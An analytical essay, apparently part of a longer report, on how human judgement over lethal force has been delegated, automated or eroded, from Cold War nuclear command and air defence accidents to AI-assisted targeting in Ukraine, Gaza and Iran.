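In March 1964 Lyndon Johnson approved updated instructions, which he understood to be basically the same as those Eisenhower had approved and John F. Kennedy had continued. That autumn his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, made the delegation of nuclear authority an election issue. Johnson replied in a speech on 16 September that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him privately in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* that commanders had latitude in some cases to decide that contacting the president would take too long. Bundy suggested that the administration might need to take account of this in its public statements.

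The instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance", were also dangerously rigid. Burr (2012) explains in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that they called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, regardless of which country had attacked, whether it had used nuclear weapons, or whether the attack was an accident. On 14 October 1968 Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended a change. According to notes of the meeting released by the National Security Archive, the orders were meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old version. The next day Johnson agreed that commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible, and should answer a conventional attack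 with conventional weapons.

The exception to the presidential rule lasted through at least three presidencies, and the main known revision made it narrower. Competition contributed to both the exception and its narrowing. Fear of a sudden Soviet attack led to the delegation, and the growth of Soviet nuclear forces in the 1960s made an automatic full response look suicidal. Military chiefs supported the narrower orders, which fits Horowitz's view that commanders dislike losing control of their weapons.

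It is unclear how much delegation remains. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not settle the question. No commander is known to have used the authority, but no attack is known to have met its conditions either. Its history is therefore better evidence of how officials wrote the rule than of how a commander would have applied it.

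### Coded locks

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces had physical access to some of them. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher authorities send with the order to use it. An officer therefore cannot arm the weapon simply by deciding to break the presidential rule.

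A coded lock restrains people only as long as they don't have the code. A commander with advance authority to fire must either hold the code already or control weapons that have no lock. For decades the US Navy had no comparable locks on its submarine missiles, because a submarine might be out of contact when the order came. Whether a service used locks depended on whether it worried more about an unauthorised launch or about a weapon that would not fire in a war.

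Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and prominent researcher on nuclear command, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had secretly set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The US Air Force told Congress in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. The public evidence does not resolve the dispute. If Blair was right, the lock would have been only a nominal check because any crew could open it, although launching still took more than one officer.

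### Minutes to decide, and the Soviet Perimeter system

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. Because an accurate strike could destroy American missiles in their silos, planners have long kept the option of launching them after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. Officers must first detect and assess the attack and reach the president, who may then have less than ten minutes to decide. The president chooses mainly from plans that military staff wrote in advance.

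Officers have used the minutes between a warning and a launch decision to judge that an alarm was false. On 9 November 1979 a training scenario in the American warning centre's computers appeared as a large Soviet attack, until officers checked the sensors directly and found no sign of one. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. In his 2013 nuclear guidance, Barack Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but kept the ability to do it.

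The Soviet Union approached the problem differently with Perimeter, a command system that entered service in 1985. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer whose recollections David Hoffman used in his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). It describes roughly these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership turns the system on and gives permission in advance for a retaliatory strike.
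2. Sensors look for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether the duty crew can still communicate with the military leadership.
4. If there have been explosions and the leadership is silent, the authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers go ahead, they launch special rockets that fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

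Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it. A launch still depended on officers in the bunker, though they would have had little information and strong instructions. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made hasty decisions less likely. A leader who trusted the system to retaliate could wait to see whether a warning was real, instead of having to decide within minutes whether to launch or risk losing the ability to do so. Advance authorisation here gives up judgement over the retaliatory launch to gain time for judging the warning. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sensors and on officers who would never have faced such a decision. The system would also have been a better deterrent if the Soviet Union had told its rivals about it.

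### The American and Chinese statement of 2024

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not joined it. The two leaders did not define human control or provide for inspections.

Their statement allows nearly everything described above, because a general acting on Eisenhower's instructions and the officers in Perimeter's bunker are all human. It rules out a machine that decides to launch by itself. Neither government had shown any wish to build one, so the promise was easy to make and will probably last. The statement does not limit the use of AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, where a mistake could mislead the person who decides.

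In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would turn part of that policy into a prohibition by banning the use of AI to decide on a launch. Neither measure obliges China to do the same.

### How air defences move from manual to automatic fire

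Air defence crews face the same shortage of time on a smaller scale, but they make the decision to fire far more often. They must detect an object, track it, identify it, decide whether to attack it, and then fire. Automation can take over these steps one at a time. The decision to fire is usually the last, and a crew can hand it over by changing a setting.

Phalanx, the ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles by itself, also has a manual mode, in which it finds and tracks a missile, then waits for a sailor to fire. Watts told the British parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that Phalanx needs no immediate human supervision in automatic mode. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, covers a much larger area. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four Aegis settings. In three of them, a person must act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth,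 the ship fires by itself at anything that matches criteria the captain approved beforehand.

Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air defence missile system, has two firing modes. Hawley (2017), who worked on such weapons for more than 35 years as an army psychologist, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In both modes the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. An operator must then authorise any launch in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

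| System | With a person approving the shot | In automatic mode | What people still decide in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The gun tracks the target and a sailor fires | The gun fires at whatever meets its criteria | When to turn the mode on, and whether to stop the gun |
| Aegis | The crew order the launch, with varying help from the computer | The ship fires at anything that fits the captain's criteria | The criteria, when to apply them, and whether to stop |
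| Patriot | An operator authorises each engagement | The battery fires unless someone intervenes | The mode, whether launchers are ready, and whether to abort a missile in flight |

The most important human decision about automatic mode is whether to turn it on. Turning it on authorises firing in advance, much like the group approval in the earlier time-budget example, and how sound that decision is depends on how well the crew can predict what will fly into range. When a warship is alone in mid-ocean, a fast object skimming the waves towards it is almost certainly a missile. It would be reckless to assume the same of a fast object approaching near an airport.

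American law barely specifies how much human judgement is enough. A 1987 provision allows certain missile defences to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, count Patriot among the systems it covers and note that the phrase is undefined. Hawley found that a similar requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defence, because officials considered it met by "having a warm body at the system's control station". A later section of the U.S. Code's *Missile Defense* chapter reserves decisions to engage a missile to federal employees and members of the armed forces. Its main purpose is to stop the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription from private companies, though read literally it would also bar software from making those decisions.

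### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system fired only after the captain, Will Rogers, approved the attack. His crew had told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was approaching.

Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, shortly after taking off from a joint civilian and military airport. He decided to fire at 10:51. The Pentagon's inquiry, which Bode and Watts quote, found that he had "an extremely short decision window". His crew had sent warnings and took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the channels they used.

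The worst error concerned altitude. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, while Aegis correctly showed it climbing. A change of track number may explain the mistake. Aegis first assigned the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen a descending aircraft. The officer responsible for air defence could have checked the altitude on his own display before Rogers fired, but did not.

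A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, received the same radar data. Its captain did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter, and his specialists recognised its civilian signal almost as the *Vincennes* fired. So four minutes was enough for one crew to reach a better judgement. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, whose ship was in a gun battle and seemed to be the aircraft's target.

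The US navy had already loosened its rules under pressure before the *Vincennes* fired. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The frigate's captain had watched the jet for an hour and chosen not to attack it. The navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to fire first. The *Vincennes* inquiry blamed stress, among other things, and called for research. A seven-year programme led the navy to redesign parts of the Aegis display. The changes made it easier for captains to judge well but did not limit when they could fire.

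### Patriot, 1984 to 2003

When the army introduced Patriot in January 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Engineers had taken that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a computer is more likely to misidentify something.

The rule lasted seven years, until the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. These arrived too fast for an operator to manage every step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The army first claimed that Patriot had destroyed 79% of the Scuds aimed at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those aimed at Israel, but a later congressional report put the total below 9%. By then, according to Hawley, success had made the army complacent. It kept relying on automatic mode and cut crews' training and experience. Hawley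 warned officials in 1992 that this would lead to trouble, but "got nowhere".

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Patriot crew came to fire. Their computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

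Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Other safeguards had failed too. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider view of the airspace. The officer who decided to fire was 22 and had just finished training, according to Scharre's book.

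The second accident, on 2 April, came from an attempt to restore human judgement. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radio interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge of several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, making the launchers ready allowed them to fire, and the first available one did. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the missile it fired hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The tactical director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode, or may have forgotten in the rush.

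A human-judgement requirement can therefore fail even when a person is in the loop, as with the Tornado, or when a person does not understand which action counts as the decision. The army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, which Hawley thought was unjustified because crews had done what the army had taught them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But friendly aircraft flew 41,000 missions over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.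 Crews trained to trust the computer would have been acting on alarms that were much less reliable than its error rate suggested.

### The changes after 2003

After the second accident the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from an air force controller for each engagement. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports on an army briefing that recommended operating the system manually and making every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries cut off from headquarters, like the one that hit the Tornado. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reviewed the crews' performance because two of eleven engagements (18%) had hit friendly aircraft.

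Similar limits on Patriot's authority were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. The army had also begun to train crews on accidents like those of 2003 and to teach them to question the computer's classifications. But it had not lengthened the training much, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes kept happening in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

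The new rule was strict partly because it did little harm at the time. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask the air force for permission, and Hawley writes that the change "took Patriot out of the fight", but Iraq happened to launch no more missiles. If Iraq had launched another twenty, commanders might have restored the crews' authority within days.

### Did air defence lower the standard?

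Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems from around the world, along with several accidents, and argue that these weapons have changed what armed forces regard as acceptable human control. As manufacturers automated more steps, operators went from active controllers to monitors who must detect a rare error in a machine they may not understand, sometimes within seconds. Several short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Bode and Watts say real control requires a person to understand how the system picks its targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine. They think an unspoken norm has developed that doesn't require these conditions, and that it undermines the attempt in Geneva to agree on a stricter one.

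Some later events fit their argument. In 2012, the American directive exempted supervised air defences from senior review, decades after navies had started using them. In 2026, Singapore cited air defence when it resisted a duty to keep judgement available throughout an operation. Existing practice clearly shaped what these governments would accept, but that doesn't show that the standard fell. Phalanx has had an automatic mode since it entered service in 1980, so its operators did not lose a role they once had.

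Patriot is the best evidence that rules requiring human judgement weaken over time, because the army wrote down a rule against automatic fire and then abandoned it. It is also the best evidence that the decline can be reversed, since officials restored human permission in 2003 and kept some form of it for at least 14 years. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but regard them as tactical adjustments that left the trend towards automation intact. They are right about the equipment, because the army kept the automatic mode, but taking away a battery's right to defend itself was more than a minor change to the rules on who may fire.

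Accidents did not always make rules stricter. The *Stark* lost 37 sailors because its captain held fire, and the navy loosened its rules. The *Vincennes* killed 290 foreign civilians, and the navy mainly improved its displays. Patriot missiles killed three British and American airmen, and the air force took away the crews' authority to fire. Three cases cannot prove a pattern, but they fit the two-state game, in which a government responds to harm to its own side. If so, accidents will do most to protect human judgement when the weapon kills people on its own side.

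An Iranian case shows how a stricter rule can fail while the danger is still present. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an air defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. By the Iranian military's account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and sought permission to fire, but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic. With about ten seconds to decide, he fired without permission. Patriot crews in Iraq never faced such a situation under the 2003 rule.

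More human involvement is not always safer. *War on the Rocks' When the world's at stake* argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work worse, and gives ship defences against very fast threats as an example. Hawley agrees that a mass missile attack can require near-autonomous operation, and warns that a crew can trust the machine too little as well as too much. Bode and Watts provide strong evidence of how human control fails, but much weaker evidence of how often. They chose well-known disasters for their closest study, so their cases cannot show how often operators prevented a mistake or how many ships automatic fire saved. They also had to rely heavily on manufacturers' publicity and press reports, because armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret.

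The latest American guidance on shooting down drones puts pressure on officials who approve the weapons, though it does not change who approves an engagement. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 28 September told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, and to speed up safety reviews and approvals of software and radio frequencies. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. Neither article mentions a similar record of mistaken approvals. Officials will therefore have to account for a refusal at once, but may not have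 to explain a hasty approval unless something goes wrong.

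## Current wars: Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In air defence, the speed of the incoming missile limits how long a crew has to decide. In Ukraine, the main pressure on human judgement is radio jamming, which can cut a pilot off from a drone seconds before it strikes. In Gaza and Iran, it has been the number of targets that Israeli and American commanders wanted to hit. Much of the evidence from these wars comes from anonymous officers, drone makers and intelligence services, who often have a stake in how events are portrayed.

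### Jamming and the last kilometre in Ukraine

The most common strike weapon at the Ukrainian front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into its target while watching video from its camera. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Russia and Ukraine have raised production to millions a year.

The pilot of an FPV drone sends commands and receives video over a radio link, which a jammer disrupts with noise. Jamming works best near the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the enemy's equipment. It brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach a target, according to a Forbes article that Euromaidan Press (2025) summarises.

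Guidance in the last stretch of flight gets round the problem by moving the final steering onto the drone. In outline it works like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone by hand and finds a target in the video.
2. The pilot marks the target, and a small computer on board stores what it looks like.
3. The computer finds the same object in each new camera image and steers towards it.
4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on to the marked target.

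This automatic stretch covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). At 100 km/h, a plausible speed for such a drone, it lasts about 4 to 36 seconds. A pilot who loses the link in that time cannot call off the attack if the target truck turns out to be an ambulance. Crews also give up the ability to call off an attack when they launch a fire-and-forget missile, and the American directive would class the drone, like the missile, as semi-autonomous.

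Ukraine has adopted AI guidance for drones quickly. It ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000, or about 0.5%, definitely had AI guidance. For 2025, the government planned to have it in roughly half of the drones it bought, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The war newsletter Trench Art reports that large-scale use began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing drones.

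It is less certain how much the guidance helps. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10%. The official blamed the low rates mainly on jamming and predicted about 80% for drones with AI. Developers later claimed to have reached 80%, but a commander in Ukraine's National Guard who tested the drones described mixed results, and Forbes concluded that human pilots were still better. However, a pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters in November 2025 about hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the extra guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". The 80% figure comes from a forecast and from developers' claims, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary unit would achieve.

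Even if the figure is right, it does not measure the value of removing human judgement. Suppose 40 of 100 drones hit their targets without terminal guidance and 80 do with it. A person chose the target in both cases, so an army can gain the 40 extra hits and still require people to select targets. Terminal guidance therefore removes some of the pressure to drop that requirement, but the pressure returns when a drone must attack something that no pilot can see before the link fails.

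Ukraine's long-range strike drones fly through jammed satellite navigation and dense air defences. According to the defence ministry, an operator controls the drone at first, and onboard systems take over "navigation and targeting" once it reaches a designated grid on the map (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Who selects the target then depends on what planners loaded before launch, and the ministry's description fits two possibilities. If planners loaded pictures of a particular fuel depot, a person chose the target and the drone only has to recognise it. If they programmed it to look for any missile launcher in the grid, the drone selects the target, and the directive would class it as autonomous.

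CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukrainian systems may operate without direct human control but typically do not find, select and attack targets by themselves. This describes how the systems operate, not a rule limiting them. Where the limit comes from immature software, it may last only until the software improves.

### Russia's V2U and the argument over full autonomy

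In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service, the HUR, described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that it said can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Its computer combines a Chinese circuit board with an AI module from the American company Nvidia. Russia reportedly sends the drones out in groups of two to about six.

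If that account is right, the V2U goes well beyond terminal guidance. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, adds that the drone needs no communication channel and has attacked groups of people, including at markets. Without a channel, nobody can watch or stop the drone, so any human judgement has to come before launch. However, the entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports. An earlier entry, OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), covers one article describing autonomous strikes in the Sumy region and another, from the Kyiv Post, apparently denying that current drones use AI for control.

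The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify targets and some communication with that operator, and that they could not adapt to battlefield conditions without human help. CSIS likewise found in 2026 that nobody had yet fielded full autonomy.

Part of this disagreement is about how to define autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War uses a demanding definition, under which a drone must be able to cope with the unexpected. The American directive's definition depends only on who selects the target. A crude drone that dives on the first thing resembling a truck would not meet the institute's definition but would still be an autonomous weapon under the directive. It would probably be more dangerous than a drone that adapts well.

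The remaining questions are factual, and engineers can answer only some of them by examining captured wreckage. Taking a V2U apart can show that it carries a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, and perhaps which kinds of object the software can identify. It is harder to work out from the parts what the Russian crew set the drone to do on a given flight. After an attack on a market, for example, the wreckage may not show whether the software mistook a crowd for soldiers or somebody in Russia chose the market as the target.

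The V2U could affect how long other countries' rules last, depending on what they infer from it. It is one of the better public examples the White House could have given in June 2026 to support its claim that competitors neglect human oversight. But the main source on the drone is the intelligence service of Ukraine, which Russia is trying to conquer and which needs Western weapons. Bob Work's condition for rethinking American restraint could therefore seem to be met before anyone outside Russia knew how Russian crews were using the drone.

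### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

In 2021 an Israeli officer who called himself "Brigadier General Y.S." published the book *The Human-Machine Team*. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets, according to Progressive Hub, and argued that AI could remove it. Yuval Abraham identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, in *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article published in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call on 3 April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza. The article described a system much like the one the general had wanted.

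Lavender is a program that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's account rests on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI targeting. They told him that in the first weeks the army relied on Lavender almost completely, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. According to +972 Magazine, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. Officers had no duty to check thoroughly why the program had picked a person or to look at the raw intelligence.

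Longreads (2024) quotes a passage in which one officer estimated spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Another officer, whom Abraham calls B., spoke of verifying a target "for just a few seconds". Common Dreams also quotes B. as saying that officers had made checks "at first".

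Confirming that the target is male catches only one kind of mistake. It can stop an attack when the machine has pointed to a woman, but a man marked by mistake will always pass. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it, and the check would have missed most of them. The army had in effect judged a sample and applied the result to everyone. That method is reasonable for accepting a batch of ammunition but poor for deciding whether a particular man is a combatant, because a 90% accuracy rate doesn't show which names are wrong.

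A short check was also partly a staffing choice. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each it takes about 6,170 hours, which 20 officers could finish in 39 eight-hour working days. Hamas did not have a faster targeting program that made waiting dangerous, though an army in a hurry might still refuse to wait that long. The demand for speed came mainly from the army's wish to attack more people sooner.

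The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI. It describes the results as advisory and maintains that people make the key targeting decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). This contradicts Abraham's witnesses less than it appears to, because an officer who approves a name after looking at it for 20 seconds has still made the decision, with the machine only giving advice. The witnesses described how little thought went into these decisions, which the military's statement about who had the authority to make them doesn't address. A human-judgement requirement that specifies only who decides would allow everything the witnesses described.

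Six witnesses cannot show how common the 20-second check was. They may have served in only a few units, and they mainly describe the early stages of the war, after which checks may have become stricter or looser. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the accounts with the Guardian, which gives some reassurance that Abraham reported them faithfully but adds no independent witnesses. Still, all six had direct experience, and if they are right, officers went from checking individuals to approving a list within about two weeks. By comparison, the US Army's rule against firing Patriot missiles automatically lasted seven years, though there was no war to test it for six of those years.

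### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone and radar data, and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to a Reuters figure cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026). Senior officials said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude alongside Maven.

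Nothing in these accounts suggests that Maven could launch a weapon. People took its recommendations and ordered the strikes, as is still expected under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. Maven resembles the hypothetical headquarters program that picks a tank for a drone to hit, and it probably doesn't need senior review for the same reason.

A thousand targets in a day may leave too little time for serious judgement, but the time per target depends heavily on how the approvals are organised. One person approving every target and working all 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, though nobody has reported that one person did this. All the arrangements in the table are hypothetical.

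| Who approves 1,000 targets | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| One person, working for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten people at a time, for 24 hours in shifts | 14 minutes |
| 20 people at a time, for 24 hours in shifts | 29 minutes |
| 20 people, in five eight-hour days before the war | 48 minutes |

The last row is there because armed forces can prepare an opening attack in advance. An officer may approve a target on Tuesday for a missile strike on Saturday. The rate of strikes alone therefore does not prove that approvals were a formality.

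These averages of the time available do not prove that the reviews were careful either, since an officer with 29 minutes may use one. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must each review the same target in turn, the same staff has less time for each review. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate was "exceedingly small", but he did not give a figure in minutes.

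*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmation. On this account, commanders used the time saved to get through more targets rather than to check each one more carefully.

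As in Gaza, the pressure did not come from an enemy whose machines chose targets faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If so, speeding up the human step gained them less than they believed. In the two-state game, a state that overestimates the gain from dropping a rule can drop it even when it would do better to keep it.

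### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American databases still listed the school's site as a military facility.

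The listing was years out of date. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. Torpey says an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

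People close to the investigation disagree about why nobody caught the error in time. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error in wartime. An old record can mislead people without AI. But the record's age only explains why it was wrong in 2026. It doesn't explain why no one questioned it before the strike.

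The officials who spoke to Bloomberg partly blamed trust in the software. Planners entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

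CNN's sources gave a different account in July. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports their claim that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources instead describe people who relied on a warning that never came. The accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in a program other than Maven, or reached different people from those who trusted Maven.

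The two explanations call for different fixes. If users trusted software that gave no warning, better software and training might have saved the school, and Palantir's new feature is a sensible response. If officials dismissed the alerts because they were in a hurry, they would probably have dismissed another one too. A rule that a person must verify any record older than a set age before approving the target would have done more, if commanders had accepted the delay.

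Another safeguard, the department's teams for reducing harm to civilians, had almost gone by the time the war began. The teams had lost roughly 90% of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left, Torpey reports. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack. With 1,000 targets on the opening day, Central Command's one remaining reviewer would have had about 86 seconds for each, even working around the clock.

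Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI copying existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. This seems the most plausible explanation for Minab. The software and the pace probably let an old human error through when somebody might otherwise have checked a map, though a slower staff might also have trusted the database.

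The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. The mission considered human approval insufficient because the law also required people to check the target. Donald Trump had blamed Iran in March, and the defence department declined to comment on the mission's report.

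### Findings and logs that remain secret

The Pentagon has investigated the Minab strike but not published its findings. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit a school. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, an independent investigator's findings reached Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further study. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March what part Maven played in the strike. In a letter of 13 July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded the complete, unredacted investigation.

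In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased, almost nine months after the strike.

Publication might not answer the question about human judgement in any case. An investigation of the Minab strike can establish why the school was on a target list, but it cannot show whether officers examined that day's other targets more carefully. Journalism from all three wars has the same limit. Reporters can learn that a practice existed, as Abraham did, and can often date it and describe how it worked. But they hear mostly from people with something to regret or defend, and they find approvals that ended in disaster much more easily than cases in which an officer examined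 a recommendation closely and rejected it.

The missing evidence is a record of who approved each target, when they opened the file, what they looked at, and when they decided. Targeting software could probably record most of this automatically. The number of refusals would be especially informative. If officers refused 80 of the first 1,000 recommendations, for example, some of them were clearly exercising judgement. If they refused none, either the recommendations were excellent or the approvals were a formality, and investigators could check a sample of the targets to find out which.

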